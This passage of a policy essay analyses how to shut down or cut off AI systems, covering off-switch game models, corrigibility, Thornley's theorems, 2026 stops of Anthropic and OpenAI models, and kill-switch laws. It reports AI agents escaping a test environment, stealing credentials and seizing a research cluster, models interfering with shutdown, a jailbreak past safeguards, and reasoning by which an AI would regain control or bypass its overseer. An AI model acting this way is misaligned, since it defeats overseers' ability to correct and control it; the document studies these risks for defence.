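Switching the robot off is worth 0 in the game because the robot then does nothing. After a deauthorisation, the water AI can still detect leaks and forecast demand. One way to represent this is to replace the 0 with v, the value the system expects from continuing to run without authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not analyse this case, and the numbers below are only illustrative. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general model that also lets the "off" outcome have a value other than zero.

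With a human who judges correctly, deferring is now worth E[max(U, v)]. If v is 2, the less confident robot gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 by deferring, compared with 6 before. Both robots also tolerate more mistakes:

| Robot's probability that its plan is good | Value of acting | Error rate at which deference ends, if the human shuts the robot down | Error rate at which deference ends, if the human removes only its authority |
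|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.05 | about 0.07 |

A system that keeps some of its work when people cut it off loses less, so it has less reason to resist. But the effect is small for a confident system, which is the kind that most needs a reason to defer.

The larger difference is that a system still running after it is cut off can keep receiving readings and revising its estimates, which a system that is off cannot do. Suppose an engineer who errs 5% of the time cuts off the confident robot. She has either correctly stopped a bad plan (0.05 × 0.95) or mistakenly stopped a good one (0.95 × 0.05). These are equally likely, so the robot should lower its probability that the plan was good from 95% to 50%. Acting is then worth 0, less than the 2 it gets by continuing to run without authority, so it has no reason to regain control.

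If the overnight readings then raise the probability to 70%, acting is worth 4, and the AI estimates that regaining control is the better option. New readings could have this effect at any time during the lock-out. The city can reduce the problem by giving the AI a legitimate way to submit its readings and ask for a review, since the engineer's answer would be new information. But if she refuses and the AI's estimate stays high, it still has a reason to regain control. The lock-out therefore has to stay at full strength for as long as it lasts.

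Making v very large would not help. If running without authority were worth more to the system than having authority, it would have a reason to get itself cut off, perhaps by behaving badly.

### When each side has information the other lacks

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

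| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the person has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Always deferring is therefore worth 1 overall.

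The person and the AI do better if the AI defers to her only when the code is for the new version and runs old-version code without asking, which loses at most 1. This policy has a payoff of 7/4. They get the best result when the AI sometimes bypasses her, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes no errors.

The problem in this example disappears if the AI tells her which code it has, because she can then decide correctly in all four cases, and always deferring is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. They also construct cases in which a partial improvement, either giving the person more information or adding one message to those the AI can send, means that the AI should defer less often.

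This is an argument for showing the waterworks' engineers the readings behind a pumping plan as well as the plan itself. But an engineer can't take in thousands of readings, so the AI may still sometimes have a reason to bypass her.

### Making the system indifferent to its button

Soares and colleagues tried instead to give the system goals that make it indifferent to shutdown. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. When it changes itself or builds other systems, it must preserve people's ability to correct it.

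"Corrigibility" studies a simplified case in which a system with a shutdown button gets one score for normal work and another for shutting down after the button is pressed. If the shutdown score is too low, the system has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the system has a reason to make them press it, and might deliberately cause harm to do so.

*Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to the shutdown score so that it always equals the score the system expects from normal work. If the system expects 10 from normal work and 1 from shutting down, the correction is 9. The correction changes with the system's expectations, so the system has no reason to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. The correction doesn't depend on what the system does after the press, so shutting down properly is still its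 best response.

Soares and colleagues found that this method gives the system no reason to keep its shutdown working. Suppose the system is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the shutdown button would reduce its score for normal work from 10 to 9. Without that feature, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which scores −1,000. But the correction would then rise to 1,010, so the system's expected score would be 10 whether or not anyone pressed the button. With the feature it would be only 9, so the system leaves the feature out. The AI at the waterworks might similarly build helper programs that keep running the pumps after a lock-out. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but it makes the system act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

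The method can also give the system a reason to press its own button. In another of their examples, the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from just watching the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. After a press, the correction gives the system the score it would expect in cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm, those cases are all heads, so the system gets 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. By the same logic, if people tended to press the button after results that the system scored highly, it would have a reason to change that tendency.

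Soares and colleagues also ask what "shut down" should mean for a system that controls heavy machinery. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building could keep parts of the system active for days. They found no satisfactory definition to write into the system's goals. A lock-out partly avoids this difficulty, because engineers can choose the safe state and build it into the equipment.

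### Learning despite interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error may also learn to avoid whatever leads people to interrupt it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, shows that *off-policy* learning methods can learn the same behaviour as if nobody had interfered, with some limits on how often the interruptions occur.

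An off-policy method, such as the widely used Q-learning, values a situation by the best action available in it, even if something else happened. An on-policy method, such as Sarsa, values it by what the system did next. Suppose the water AI is learning to choose between two pumping plans. Plan A scores 10 if it runs to the end, but engineers interrupt half of its runs midway and switch to the fixed schedule, which scores 2. Plan B scores 7 and is never interrupted. The on-policy learner gives plan A an average of 6 and settles on plan B, so it has learned to avoid being interrupted. The off-policy learner values the midpoint of plan A by its best continuation, which scores 10, so it keeps choosing plan A.

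This protects the engineers' freedom to interrupt, but it discards the information in their decision. If they interrupted plan A because it was damaging the pipes, the off-policy learner would keep choosing that plan until somebody corrected the scoring. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the interruption is evidence that the plan is bad. Orseau and Armstrong studied whether interruptions distort learning, not whether the best plan allows them, so their result does not show that a system able to plan ahead would leave its off-switch alone.

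### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows how hard it is to design a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its three theorems apply to systems that meet conditions most designers would consider harmless. One such condition is that the system ranks outcomes consistently, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

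The first theorem is that a system will try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers a press. This assumes that the system gives up nothing by tampering, looks at least one step ahead, and has no objection to tampering in itself.

The second theorem suggests that a useful system will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines a system that can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system can compare every pair, each short run can tie with at most one long run, because the long runs all rank differently. So at most six pairs are ties, and in at least 30 the system prefers one run to the other.

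Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient a system is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. For example, a system patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will in some cases give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of tomorrow's 101. But patience is also part of what makes a system useful.

Developers could train a system to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this, because they can't tell whether it has learned to avoid tampering in general or only the kinds it met in training. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the system from tampering when it has an unusually attractive opportunity.

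Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes what a system prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A shutdown request can likewise change a system's choice, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. A system that gives weight to people's wishes will also not rank obeying and disobeying equally. Thorstad concludes that further assumptions are needed to show that a system would resist an urgent shutdown request meant to prevent a catastrophe.

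This is a fair criticism of predictions that resistance is likely. It offers an operator less reassurance, because it depends on the system treating the request as good evidence or giving weight to people's wishes. Carey's result shows how a programming error can stop the system from treating the request as good evidence, and Thornley's doubts about training apply to whether it will give weight to people's wishes.

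### Preferences that ignore how long the system runs

The second and third theorems assume that the system can compare any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training systems that violate this assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. Such a system prefers five facts to four in runs of the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from ranking the two runs equally, because the system still has no preference when either run gains an extra fact, which would break a tie.

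Suppose people will shut the system down early with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone. It would then find four facts in a short run and ten in a long one, or seven on average. If it tampered, it would find one fact fewer in either case, but the chance of early shutdown would fall to 0.1, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. A system that maximises the average number of facts would tamper. Thornley's system compares only runs of the same length. Tampering makes both short and long runs worse, so the system leaves the button alone.

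Thorstad objects that such neutrality can make a system much less useful. He describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collected coins on a small grid and could lengthen the game by pressing a button. Agents trained to be neutral learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, even when the long game offered more coins. The loss grows with the number of coins the long game offers. For a lock-out, some of this neutrality is welcome, because people should decide how long a system keeps its authority. But a repair robot would be bad at its job if it had no preference for staying on until the repair was finished.

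The proposal would also need adapting for lock-outs, which do not end the system's run. Designers would have to define length as the time the system has authority, and the grid experiments did not test that definition.

Another objection is that a system with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It might exchange a long run with ten facts for a short run with five, since it prefers neither, and then exchange that for a long run with nine. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for making choices in sequence and proves that a system following it can avoid such losses. However, once a system following the rule has settled on a plan that includes a long run, it might stick to that plan and resist the button.

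*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving the shutdown instruction priority over every other task, so that no amount of progress on those tasks can outweigh it. This would deal with Thornley's worry that a learned dislike of tampering might be too weak. The priority would not help if the system failed to recognise the instruction, and a forged instruction would get the same priority as a real one. Soares and colleagues had already warned that a related instruction, to preserve the ability to shut down "at all costs", might lead a system to waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

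### Designing a lock-out that does not need consent

According to Perez, research on resistance has made progress but has not produced a robust solution. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, although Thorstad cautions that one leading study used a single task with no serious harm at stake. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *ShutdownMod*, and none complied in every scenario.

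A lock-out should therefore work without the system's consent. In the models, a system can have good reasons to accept being cut off, but they depend on facts that operators can't check in an emergency, such as how confident the system is and whether its programmers left out an important goal. Operators also cut a system off because they suspect a fault in its goals or information, and that same fault may have removed its reason to accept being cut off. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents without knowing where it came from, so it could hardly have relied on the agents' cooperation.

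Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a system more intelligent than people might get past restrictions that seemed solid. That is a good reason to work on systems that are willing to be cut off, but the gate is still needed because no known method guarantees that willingness.

A lock-out is more likely to hold if the AI accepts it. Suppose operators overlook a usable path in one lock-out out of 20. If the AI always looks for such a path and finds it, it regains control in one lock-out out of 20. If it looks in only one lock-out out of 100, this falls to one in 2,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but the fault that prompted the lock-out may also make the AI more likely to search. The city should therefore design and test its gate as if the AI will always look for a way around it.

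A willing AI could also help with the lock-out. It could list the orders it has queued, the helper programs it has started and the credentials it has passed on, and report any maintenance connection left open. Staff would still have to check the list against their own inventory and logs, because the AI's records might omit the same overnight script that staff had forgotten.

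## Two stops of frontier models in summer 2026

Twice in the summer of 2026, people stopped frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time, without relying on the models' cooperation. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from all customers. In July, OpenAI models being tested internally left their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

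Both developers kept the models. Anthropic returned its two models to service within three weeks, while OpenAI locked away the one mainly responsible for the intrusion.

### Withdrawn in under five hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help, such as help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

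On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat.

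The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

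Anthropic could withdraw the model this quickly because its customers never had a copy. They sent requests to computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the company could cut everyone off by refusing requests there. If it had published the model's weights, as some developers do, nobody could have recalled the copies.

Unlike a lock-out, which removes a model's access to equipment, this stop removed users' access to the model. For an agent that a customer had built on Fable, the effect would have been much like MuleSoft's quarantine, which blocks the model but leaves the agent's tokens valid. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which remained available.

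### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because the order allowed an American in Paris to use Fable but not a French engineer in Boston. Anthropic therefore had to block all users to be sure of excluding every foreign national.

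A gate can enforce only the distinctions that its records contain. Suppose an official tells a waterworks to refuse any pump command that relied on a faulty pressure gauge. If the commands don't record which readings they relied on, the waterworks has to refuse them all. Designers have to add that record long before an emergency.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Some may have been among those best placed to repair the safeguards, so the order, like the 737 MAX switches, risked cutting off the people who had to correct the problem.

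Two weeks later, Lutnick relaxed the order using a different criterion, a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter of 26 June, which allowed Mythos back for those organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could enforce this because it knew which organisations were its customers. A similar list on 12 June might have spared those organisations two weeks without the model.

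### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration feared that hostile users would bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat. Officials also complained about the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken Amazon's report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access.

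Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave that task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release almost no models, because nobody knows how to rule such jailbreaks out.

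Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response did not match the findings.

Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, which makes its case harder to assess. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

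A narrow jailbreak can still be an early sign of a broader one, and an official who waits for proof of harm may act too late. That would justify a quick temporary stop, but not leaving the company to guess what it had to fix.

### The staged return

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which made sense because the government could choose its users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anyone could sign up for Fable, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers.

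Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Access through the cloud companies that resell it was to return as soon as possible.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this drawback and made several promises that had little to do with the reported fault: to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

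Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, a government could say in advance what score would trigger a stop, although companies might still dispute the score.

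### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

The intruding agents were active at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, and investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, according to the company's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials.

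When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company could stop the activity anyway because it controlled the machines and accounts the agents were using.

The agents were still running. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's internal networks and eventually gained full control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had removed the agents' authority over its own systems but had no means of removing their authority elsewhere.

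OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems, and its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, eight days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

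OpenAI's own stop took longer to complete. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible, and they had locked its weights. On 29 July they shut down one more saved version, which had been receiving little use. Like the overnight script at the waterworks, it had been forgotten, even though the company was searching hard for such things. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from it. This kept the evidence available while preventing routine use.

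### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team noticed some of them gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test was not required, according to OpenAI's technical report.

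On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet by another route.

Remote Agent's engineers knew what had gone wrong before they restored its authority. The OpenAI leaders handling the July incident repaired the service without knowing the significance of the agents' earlier behaviour, and they gave authority back to agents that were still likely to look for a way to escape.

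OpenAI could pause a model when it recognised the danger. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that the company had just described pausing another unreleased model after a separate escape from a test environment.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI changed its procedure in August. An automated monitor now checks models' internal activity, and more powerful systems investigate anything suspicious, including the models' written reasoning and tool use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

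The default decides what happens when half an hour is not enough to find out. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 serious alerts are real. Within 30 minutes, responders can show that 80 of the 95 false alarms are false, and can confirm 2 of the 5 real ones. That leaves 15 false alarms and 3 real ones undecided:

| Rule | Dangerous activities that continue | Harmless activities paused |
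|---|---|---|
| Pause only if responders confirm the danger | 3 | 0 |
| Pause unless responders show the alarm is false | 0 | 15 |
| Pause automatically at every alert | 0 | 95 |

OpenAI's rule stops three more dangerous activities than the first rule but causes 15 more needless pauses. It is worth having if letting one dangerous activity continue does more harm than five needless pauses. After the Hugging Face incident, few people would dispute that it does.

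Automatic pausing is faster, but nobody can rule out the 80 false alarms first. This is a good reason to limit it to severe cases, where even a short delay can do harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something, so up to an hour may pass before a pause. The agents at Hugging Face averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour.

The present rule also needs someone to answer the page, and the activity continues if nobody does. The rule has no effect on an attack that the monitor misses. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it says this in hindsight, after its investigators used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring caught only 8 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, and half of the 40 were never caught.

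### What false alarms cost

Monitoring uses computing power even when no alarm sounds. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to what the monitored activity uses. A needless pause also leaves expensive hardware idle and delays research. If pauses are frequent, responders may start declaring alarms false too readily, which would defeat the rule.

Hugging Face ran into another kind of false alarm while investigating the attack. It first asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruders' logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Moussouris had made a related objection to the government's order in June, saying that defenders also need to ask AI models about vulnerabilities. A safeguard that blocks more harmless requests may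 therefore slow down the people trying to stop an attack.

An operator can prepare for this by keeping a tested tool that no outside company can switch off. The waterworks should not depend on a rented AI model to analyse its logs during a lock-out, particularly if the supplier might withdraw that model the same evening.

### Authority and knowledge in different hands

In June, the government knew which models it wanted to stop, but its legal authority was uncertain. Export controls normally apply to something that leaves the country or passes to a foreigner. A Fable user receives the model's answers, but not the model itself. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether this kind of access counts as an export. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress said the order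 appeared to be a significant new use of these powers. Anthropic objected to the process but complied.

Perez points out that an executive order on AI, signed shortly before the directive, does not specify who may halt a model already in use. That month, the government also got OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model by request, without any order, though OpenAI protested. The sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act cited both the clampdowns and the Hugging Face attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

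In July, it was clear who had the authority to act, but the companies lacked the information they needed. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to defend its own systems, but it had no power over the agents and did not know whose they were. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. An agreed channel for sending such evidence to AI developers might have shortened that delay, during which the agents were attacking OpenAI itself.

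The two developers also differed in how selectively they could stop their systems. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it could only turn each model off for everyone. OpenAI first stopped the tests involved, then cut all outgoing network access from the research environment where they ran. It later paused reinforcement learning, a major form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI could then narrow the stop again because it controlled each research job separately.

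### Deciding when to restart

OpenAI restarted its research one job at a time, beginning with safety research. Each job had to meet new requirements for isolation and monitoring, and the strictest applied to work with Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might have critical hacking abilities. In late August, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said in a September statement that some work had resumed under stronger controls and other work had stayed paused.

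Restarting jobs one at a time is slower than switching everything back on at once, but if one goes wrong under the new controls, staff can stop it before the others resume. Anthropic's return had fewer steps, and the government could reverse them. In his June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

In both cases, people worked out the restart conditions after the stop. Anthropic had to negotiate with an official who had not said what would satisfy him. OpenAI set its own conditions and judged whether it had met them, while bearing the cost of each day of delay. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

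The waterworks could write down in advance which tests the AI must pass after each kind of fault. It could also require an engineer who is not responsible for the pumps' electricity bill to approve the AI's return to service, since that engineer would have less reason to rush it.

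## Laws that require a way to disable AI control

Few laws require a city to prepare to cut off the AI that runs its waterworks. Montana's legislature considered such a requirement in 2025 but removed it from the bill before passing it. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, and the European Union's AI Act requires a stop function in systems it classifies as high-risk.

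### What Montana deleted

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, set a requirement for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. If AI controlled any part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The act mainly limits government, allowing the state and its cities to restrict people's lawful use of computing only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

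This was close to a requirement for deauthorisation, but legislators then rewrote the section:

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that controls critical infrastructure | Only "critical" AI |
| Disabling the AI's control | Required | Not mentioned |
| Operating without the AI | Required a fallback plan | Not mentioned |
| Risk management policy | Reviewed every year and tested | Written after the system is in use |

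An amended version from the Montana Legislature strikes out the whole shutdown duty and inserts the new policy requirement. The title in the final text also refers to a risk management policy instead of shutdown capabilities. None of the printed versions includes a reason for the change. It suits a law meant to protect computing from regulation, and it spared deployers the cost of building and testing a fallback, but neither point shows why the legislators made it.

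The section now in force, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), requires deployers to have a reasonable policy that considers a recognised framework for managing AI risk. One framework it names, from the US standards institute NIST, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems, as Perez notes. A careful deployer might therefore still build a cut-off, but the law requires only that the deployer consider the framework.

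It is also unclear which systems the law covers. AI counts as "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define. AI intended for a "narrow procedural task" is exempt, and a utility could argue that setting a pump's speed is such a task.

The amendment may also make later rules harder to defend. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as a compelling government interest, but the enacted list mentions only a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try to require a private water company to install a cut-off, but it would have to argue that the cut-off serves a compelling interest.

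### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill places the duty on the companies that offer the models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

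Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop *inference*, the running of a trained model to produce output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies would have to be able to reduce computing power and disable capabilities, but under the bill the department would only have to consider requiring this. Moving to a backup is the most useful measure for the waterworks, but the bill does not guarantee it.

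The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if unintended conduct by an AI causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It is also covered, even without such harm, if an AI sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

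The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check by audit or inspection. The duty to preserve evidence would begin only with an order, so the bill would not prevent a company that stopped a model without one from deleting the records.

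Ordinary violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. Even the larger fine might not deter a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model. That is over $20 million a day, so the company could lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay in fines for refusing. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is probably the stronger deterrent.

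A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must fix first. Aviation law offers a better model. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and Perez explains that the agency lifted the order only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

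All the required capabilities act on the model or on access to it, so none would deal with the water AI's stored instructions or credentials. The city might also need the fixed schedule with little warning.

### Incidents the bill might miss

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems behind the two stoppages of frontier models that summer. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either stoppage.

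The bill does not cover incidents that happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident, and notes that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI would also probably count as a covered company because it offered other models to the public, including one that took part in the attack. But OpenAI could reply that the test was still running, and the bill does not define "structured testing".

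Some exclusion is necessary, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report every instance as an emergency. The drafters could end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

The June stop also fits the definitions poorly. Amazon's researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses. Officials would have had to argue that a model misused this way was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

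The reporting deadline is another weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the agents were active at Hugging Face for only five days. The government could step in during a similar attack only if the company reported it much sooner than required or officials learned of it some other way.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Supporters argue that the bill fills a legal gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), says that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Perez examined the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that none requires the developer to build a way to interrupt a running model.

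Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that shutdown controls make commercial sense because customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. He compares the controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. However, some people who want companies to have a switch may not want the government to decide when to use it.

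Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes the fullest case against the bill in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026). He warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirement and stop competing to do better. This can happen with any minimum standard, but Perez's findings suggest developers are not competing much on this feature now.

Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and the 15-day reporting period supports his doubt. He is also right that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Models with published weights are a similar gap. The bill directs the department to consider how companies release weights but provides no way to stop the copies.

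His most serious objection is that officials could abuse a switch over a technology that people use to communicate. Similar fears helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. Under the new bill, though, an order must be proportionate, Congress must receive a report, and a court can review the order.

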